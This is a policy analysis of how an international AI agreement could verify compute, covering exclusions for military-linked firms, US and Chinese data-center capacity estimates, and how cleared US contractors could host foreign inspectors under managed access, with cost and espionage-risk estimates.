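Suppose an AI agreement let each state exclude from inspection any firm that its military funds or uses, the widest of the three readings of the Pentagon's wording. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, work on the Pentagon's classified networks. If the exclusion came to cover all five, the United States could withhold about 14 million H100-equivalents. Everyone else, including China, owned about 5.7 million at the end of 2025.

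*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The researchers counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the servers could use from how much heat the units could remove, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world by computing capacity, had about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

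| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, low estimate | 36,000 | 32 days |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 14 days |
| Horinger, high estimate | 141,000 | 8 days |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | 1 day |

The gap will not close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at that site by early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

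So the United States would hide far more chips, and China would have more reason to fear the rule if its main worry was an American military with much larger models. The gap matters much less for a cap on the size of training runs. Horinger could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks, and about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the site, could do it in a year. China would need to withhold very few chips to make the cap impossible to check.

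Washington would lose more information than Beijing, because less is public about Chinese sites. The high estimate for Horinger is almost four times the low one, and an inspector who counted the chips could replace both with an actual figure. American developers announce their large sites, file for permits and answer to shareholders, so outsiders can check satellite estimates against other records. Contracts are also easier to find in the United States, where a news site could sue for them. If a Chinese firm's exclusion rested on a classified contract, nobody outside the government could confirm that the contract existed.

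Exempting military firms from inspection would also give companies a reason to want the military label. Alibaba is suing to remove the label because it hurts the company's business. Under such an agreement, the label would protect its data centers from inspection, and Beijing could cite the Pentagon's own list as evidence that Alibaba is a military firm. American negotiators could answer that the list serves purchasing rules and was never a finding about who does military work. That would be accurate, but awkward for officials who have spent years saying that these firms serve the PLA.

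Inspectors could still reach much of the computing that Chinese firms use, whatever Beijing excluded, because it is abroad. Chips in Malaysia, for instance, would fall under Malaysia's declaration, and an exclusion like the American nuclear one, which applies only at home, would not cover them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By March 2026, in comparison, Huawei's total sales of the Ascend 910C, its best chip at the time, came to about 690,000. The forecast for 2027 may be too high, since it predates an American rule of November 2026 that requires licenses for many of the chips in these foreign clouds.

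A rule that excluded only computing environments approved for classified data would suit both countries better. In China, it could build on the secrecy law, which requires computer systems that handle state secrets to meet graded security standards and pass an inspection before use. Foreigners could not see the approvals, and Chinese officials can classify information very broadly, so the rule would also need to limit the total computing power each country could exclude. Beijing would probably insist on the same absolute limit for both countries rather than the same percentage of their computing power. If each could exclude 50,000 H100-equivalents, China could withhold more than half of Horinger from inspection, and the United States less than a twentieth of Colossus 2.

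## Can a cleared contractor host foreign inspectors without losing secrets?

Even if an agreement excluded classified computing from inspection, inspectors would still visit firms that do some. A developer might have 100,000 H100-equivalents on one campus, with 5,000 of them in a classified hall. Inspectors counting the other 95,000 would walk past that hall and might ask where its cables lead. If the agreement capped the number of excluded chips, someone might also have to count the 5,000 before the hall was closed to inspectors.

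### The rules a cleared firm works under

The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out a cleared contractor's duties. The firm must appoint security officials who hold clearances and are normally US citizens. Government reviewers check the site, sometimes without notice, and the firm must inspect itself at least once a year.

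The definition of access matters most to a firm expecting inspectors. Access is "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", so an inspector who could have read a classified screen has had access, even without looking. The security officer therefore has to remove the opportunity and cannot rely on an inspector's promise not to look.

The rules on foreign visitors mostly concern customers and business partners. Foreigners who need classified information usually apply through their embassy, and the US government may approve or refuse the request. The firm must keep all other foreign visitors away from classified information. It also must not tell visitors how much access the government has authorized or what limits it has set. That would be awkward in an arms control inspection, where the two sides negotiate limits face to face, so government escorts would probably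 have to discuss them with the inspectors.

Other duties would also need adjusting. Firms must report "suspicious contacts", which include attempts to draw information out of cleared employees, but inspectors have to question employees. A firm would want its security agency to say beforehand which questions it had to report. For long visits, a firm generally needs a written plan for keeping export-controlled information from foreigners, and the resident inspectors in MIRI's draft agreement would probably trigger that requirement. A firm can request a waiver of a rule, but it must propose other safeguards and wait for approval.

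### Who would help the firm

The Pentagon has run a program since 1990 to help defense sites prepare for treaty inspections. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that carries out arms control inspections and escorts foreign inspectors, leads the program. According to *Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (1999), the program's members included the CIA, the FBI and the Energy and Commerce Departments.

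The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes the help available to contractors. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency advises firms that ask, trains and equips assistance teams, and analyzes which American secrets a particular treaty could put at risk. The NSA can lend the teams information security specialists, who would be especially useful at a data center. A standards catalog lists a 2018 version of the instruction as active.

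The part of the Pentagon that funds or administers the contract is responsible for anything the program does at a firm's site. If several parts do, the program must coordinate with each. An AI developer that sells to several commands could therefore have one customer that is ready to admit inspectors and another that prefers to seek an exclusion, as DFARS allows for nuclear inspections.

It is less clear who would lead the host team. For chemical weapons inspections, DTRA's On-Site Inspection and Building Capacity Directorate escorts inspectors at the Pentagon's declared sites, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles private ones. An AI developer's site with a classified hall would be both a commercial site and a defense site. Under the bureau's rules, a private site has four hours to consent to a challenge inspection. If an advance team is available to help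 the site prepare, its help is free.

### What managed access requires of a host

The most detailed treaty rules on managed access are in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host may take any measures necessary to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. It must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

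The permitted measures resemble those in the IAEA Subsidiary Arrangement, such as covering equipment and logging off computers. The annex adds *random selective access*, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of the things inside a building. The host cannot steer them to a harmless example, and they see only part of the site. The host may also limit chemical tests to whether a listed chemical is present, so that the tests reveal nothing else about the plant.

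A host that covers an item must still try to show that the item has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The host might lift part of a sheet, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and collect only facts related to the suspicion. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. No inspector may come from the country that requested the inspection or from the country under inspection.

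The timetable gives a host several days to prepare. At an undeclared site:

| Event | Latest time after the host gets notice |
|---|---|
| Inspectors reach the country's entry point | At least 12 hours |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 24 hours |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits | 48 hours |
| Inspectors go inside | 120 hours |

These times assume that the inspectors arrive exactly 12 hours after the notice. The visit itself may last up to 84 hours.

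### Preparing a site, step by step

Preparation starts well before any notice of an inspection, with a list of what is sensitive. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAV Instruction 5710.28A* (2018), which covers nuclear inspections, requires surveys at least once a year of which Navy programs a visit could affect, and provides for studies of their vulnerabilities. At a data center, the list would extend beyond the classified hall to items such as duty rosters, which could reveal the names of cleared staff, and delivery labels, which could show which agency ordered the servers.

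The firm and the host team work out the least that inspectors need to see to answer their question. Inspectors counting chips need to see racks and the inside of some servers, but not the operations room, where wall screens show which jobs are running. At the pre-inspection briefing, which the inspectors use to draw up their plan, the host can point out areas it considers sensitive and irrelevant.

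Next, the host chooses the inspectors' route and doors, and under the Navy's instruction it can also control the timing. A data center might bring inspectors in through the loading dock between shifts, so that they don't pass analysts on their way to work. Staff wait until last to remove papers, cover labels, switch off displays and lock away anything small enough to move, because work in the hall slows down or stops once the screens are off.

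Staff need briefing on how to answer inspectors' questions. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) includes lessons that John Walker, a British Foreign Office official, drew from Britain's practice inspections. Walker advised hosts who did not know an answer to find it out rather than give a wrong or incomplete one. Inspectors look for inconsistencies, so an engineer who guesses at a chip count could create a suspicion that takes a day to clear up.

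A firm can test its precautions with a rehearsal in which cleared employees or officials play the inspectors, walk the route and note everything they can see, hear or work out. If one of them can estimate the size of the classified hall from its cooling pipes, the firm can change the route, or the government can decide that the size does not need to be secret.

During the visit, host team members stay with the inspectors at all times. Walker recommended two meetings a day with the inspection team to deal with problems. He also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led.

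After the visit, the Navy's criminal investigators help assess whether the precautions worked and what risk remains. Under the chemical convention, the inspected state sees a draft of the inspectors' report within 20 days of the visit and can comment on it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2004 bulletin on challenge inspections. At a data center, technicians would probably search the inspectors' route for hidden devices and compare the cabling with photographs taken before the visit.

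### What practice inspections found

Britain ran its trials at government sites, mainly to learn how to protect national security and intelligence information. Walker's first lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive, as long as the access is limited and the site prepares carefully.

The US Navy refuses any access to the nuclear propulsion spaces of its ships because their layout is classified. Covers would not hide enough and would probably stop the crew from monitoring the machinery. The British lesson may still hold for most buildings, but the Navy's objection applies wherever the shape of the equipment is secret or staff cannot do their jobs with covers in place.

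By 2002 the United States, India, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had also run trial challenge inspections, some with international inspectors. Tucker notes that all the trials used teams of roughly ten people, while a real inspection of a large military or industrial site might need many more. A hypothetical inspection in the workshop proceedings he edited sent 30 inspectors to a 700-acre chemical complex.

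Between 2007 and 2010, Britain and Norway studied whether a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that another state had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and the British played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's nuclear material. The inspectors could follow the mock warhead through dismantlement using seals, cameras and radiation readings, but they could not prove that the object they saw at the start was a real warhead. The two countries also developed a detector with an *information barrier*, which takes a sensitive measurement and shows only a pass or fail light.

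None of these exercises shows how often inspection visits leak important secrets. Walker's lessons don't include how many secrets inspectors learned or in how many inspections they reached a conclusion. The Norwegian exercise used an imitation warhead, so it could test procedures but put no real design at risk. The trials support only the claim that experienced officials think hosts can manage the risk at most sites.

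### What a visit could settle at a data center

Inspectors could learn a good deal about the 5,000-chip hall even with every screen off. The host could cover all 625 of its eight-chip servers and let the inspectors choose 60 to open. If the firm had secretly put faster chips in 5% of the servers, the inspectors would have about a 4% chance of missing all of them. They could also trace cables to see whether fast links joined the servers into one training cluster or ran under the floor to the commercial halls.

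| Question | What inspectors would need to see | Could a visit with the screens off settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and of what type? | Racks and a sample of open servers | Yes |
| Could the chips train one large model together? | Switches and cables inside the hall | Yes, for the day of the visit |
| Does the hall connect to commercial chips? | Every cable that leaves the hall | Yes, for the day of the visit |
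| How soon could the hall finish a run of 10²⁶ operations? | The chip count | Yes, about 231 days |
| Did the hall train a forbidden model last month? | Job logs, and some way to test them | No |
| What data or code went into a model? | The data and code | No |

Managed access stops working when the secret and the evidence are the same thing. In a chemical plant, a sheet over a computer hides a secret but leaves the evidence, such as pipes and tanks, in view. In a data center, the log of a training run is both, so inspectors cannot check it without learning what the military was doing. The same is true of code and of a model's weights. A printed log also proves little, because the operator could have edited it.

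The closest parallel to the convention's restricted chemical tests would be a machine that reads the log and reports only whether it contains a forbidden run. Supporters of the third view want this kind of technical monitoring, and it would have to work before inspectors could answer the last two questions on a visit without learning secrets.

A chip count can still rule out some large runs. If the hall opened within the past seven months, its 5,000 chips cannot have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations. The count does not rule out smaller runs, such as one at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

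The Chemical Weapons Convention's five-day timetable for access would also be too slow. If two technicians can remove a server in 20 minutes, ten pairs could empty a hall of about 630 servers in 21 hours, before the host had to start recording the trucks leaving. The empty racks would look suspicious to inspectors, but the chips would be gone. Model weights would be even easier to remove, because Part X bars inspectors from searching people or personal cars leaving the site, so someone could carry the files out in a pocket. An AI agreement would need quicker access or a record of the chips from an earlier count.

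### What a visit would cost

Most of the published figures concern nuclear inspections. The IAEA had made only two complementary access visits in the United States by 2021. So if American agencies spent the $10 million or more a year that the Congressional Budget Office forecast, nearly all of it went to preparing for visits.

A rough estimate for the AI hall can start from the convention's 84-hour limit and the team sizes in Tucker's proceedings. The hourly rate and the number of escorts are assumptions:

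- **Escorts.** Ten inspectors working in pairs around the clock, with two escorts for each pair, would take 840 hours of escort time. Thirty inspectors would take 2,520. At $100 an hour, that is $84,000 to $252,000.
- **Preparation.** Twenty staff working ten hours a day for the five days before entry would cost another $100,000.
- **Lost computing.** If all 5,000 chips sat idle for the whole visit, the firm would lose 420,000 chip-hours. At 2025 prices, with the cost of each chip spread over four years, that is about $375,000.

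The total is between $560,000 and $730,000, less than half a percent of what the chips cost. The estimate for lost computing is probably too high, because chips can keep working while inspectors count most of the racks. Baker also roughly calculated that the direct costs of inspecting AI hardware in general would be lower than or similar to those that states already accept for nuclear inspections, provided that the rules covered only development that uses a great deal of computing.

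The financial cost doesn't include the interruption, which would probably worry a military customer most. Analysts might lose their AI tools for up to three and a half days, at a time a rival government had chosen. The firm could run their work on a spare classified system during the visit, but that system would then count toward any cap on withheld chips.

Under the same assumptions, keeping two escorts on duty at all hours for permanent inspectors would cost about $1.75 million a year. More importantly, a firm can keep its screens dark for a few days but not all year. Managed access suits short visits, so the continuous inspection in MIRI's draft would need either a separate, permanently screened-off route through the building or remote sensors.

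### Would each visit help foreign spies?

Security officers argue that an inspection brings trained foreign observers into the facility with official permission to ask questions. Even without seeing a classified document, inspectors might learn which network equipment the firm uses, where power enters the building and who works in the classified hall. A foreign intelligence service could use the equipment details to plan a cyberattack and the staff identities to choose people to recruit. A fact that seems harmless on one visit may also become revealing when combined with facts from other visits.

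In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the work of UNSCOM, the United Nations inspectors in Iraq, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. A Chinese security officer who opposed American inspectors at Horinger could cite this as a strong example, and an American officer could fear the same from China.

Supporters of inspections reply that states have taken these risks before. Baker points out that states accepted nuclear inspections even though the inspectors and their equipment work close to sensitive information. The IAEA's good record with American secrets supports their argument. The Chemical Weapons Convention tries to limit the danger by keeping the accusing country's citizens off the inspection team. That country may send an observer, who is not bound by the convention's confidentiality rules, but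 the host team decides what the observer can see.

Some of these protections would be hard to copy. A chemical inspectorate can choose inspectors from nearly 200 countries, while an AI agreement might begin with only the United States and China. Each would want its own experts in the other's data centers, as MIRI's draft provides, so the inspectors would come from the rival that security officers fear most. The good record of earlier inspectorates also leaves out any leaks that nobody noticed.

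The reply is most convincing when inspectors only count chips and trace cables. The host knows in advance what they will look at, can rehearse the route and can cover nearly everything else. Inspectors would learn the hall's size and wiring, but the state would have to declare most of that anyway under a cap on withheld compute. If inspectors had to read logs or code, the security officers would have the better argument, because showing inspectors a classified log gives them classified information.

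Baker observes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and suggests starting with a limited system for AI. A government could start even smaller, with a practice inspection in one of its own classified halls. People with clearances would play the foreign inspectors, count the chips under managed access, and then write down every secret they had inferred. No secrets would leave the building. Repeating the exercise at several sites would begin to establish a leak rate, which the chemical and warhead trials never did.
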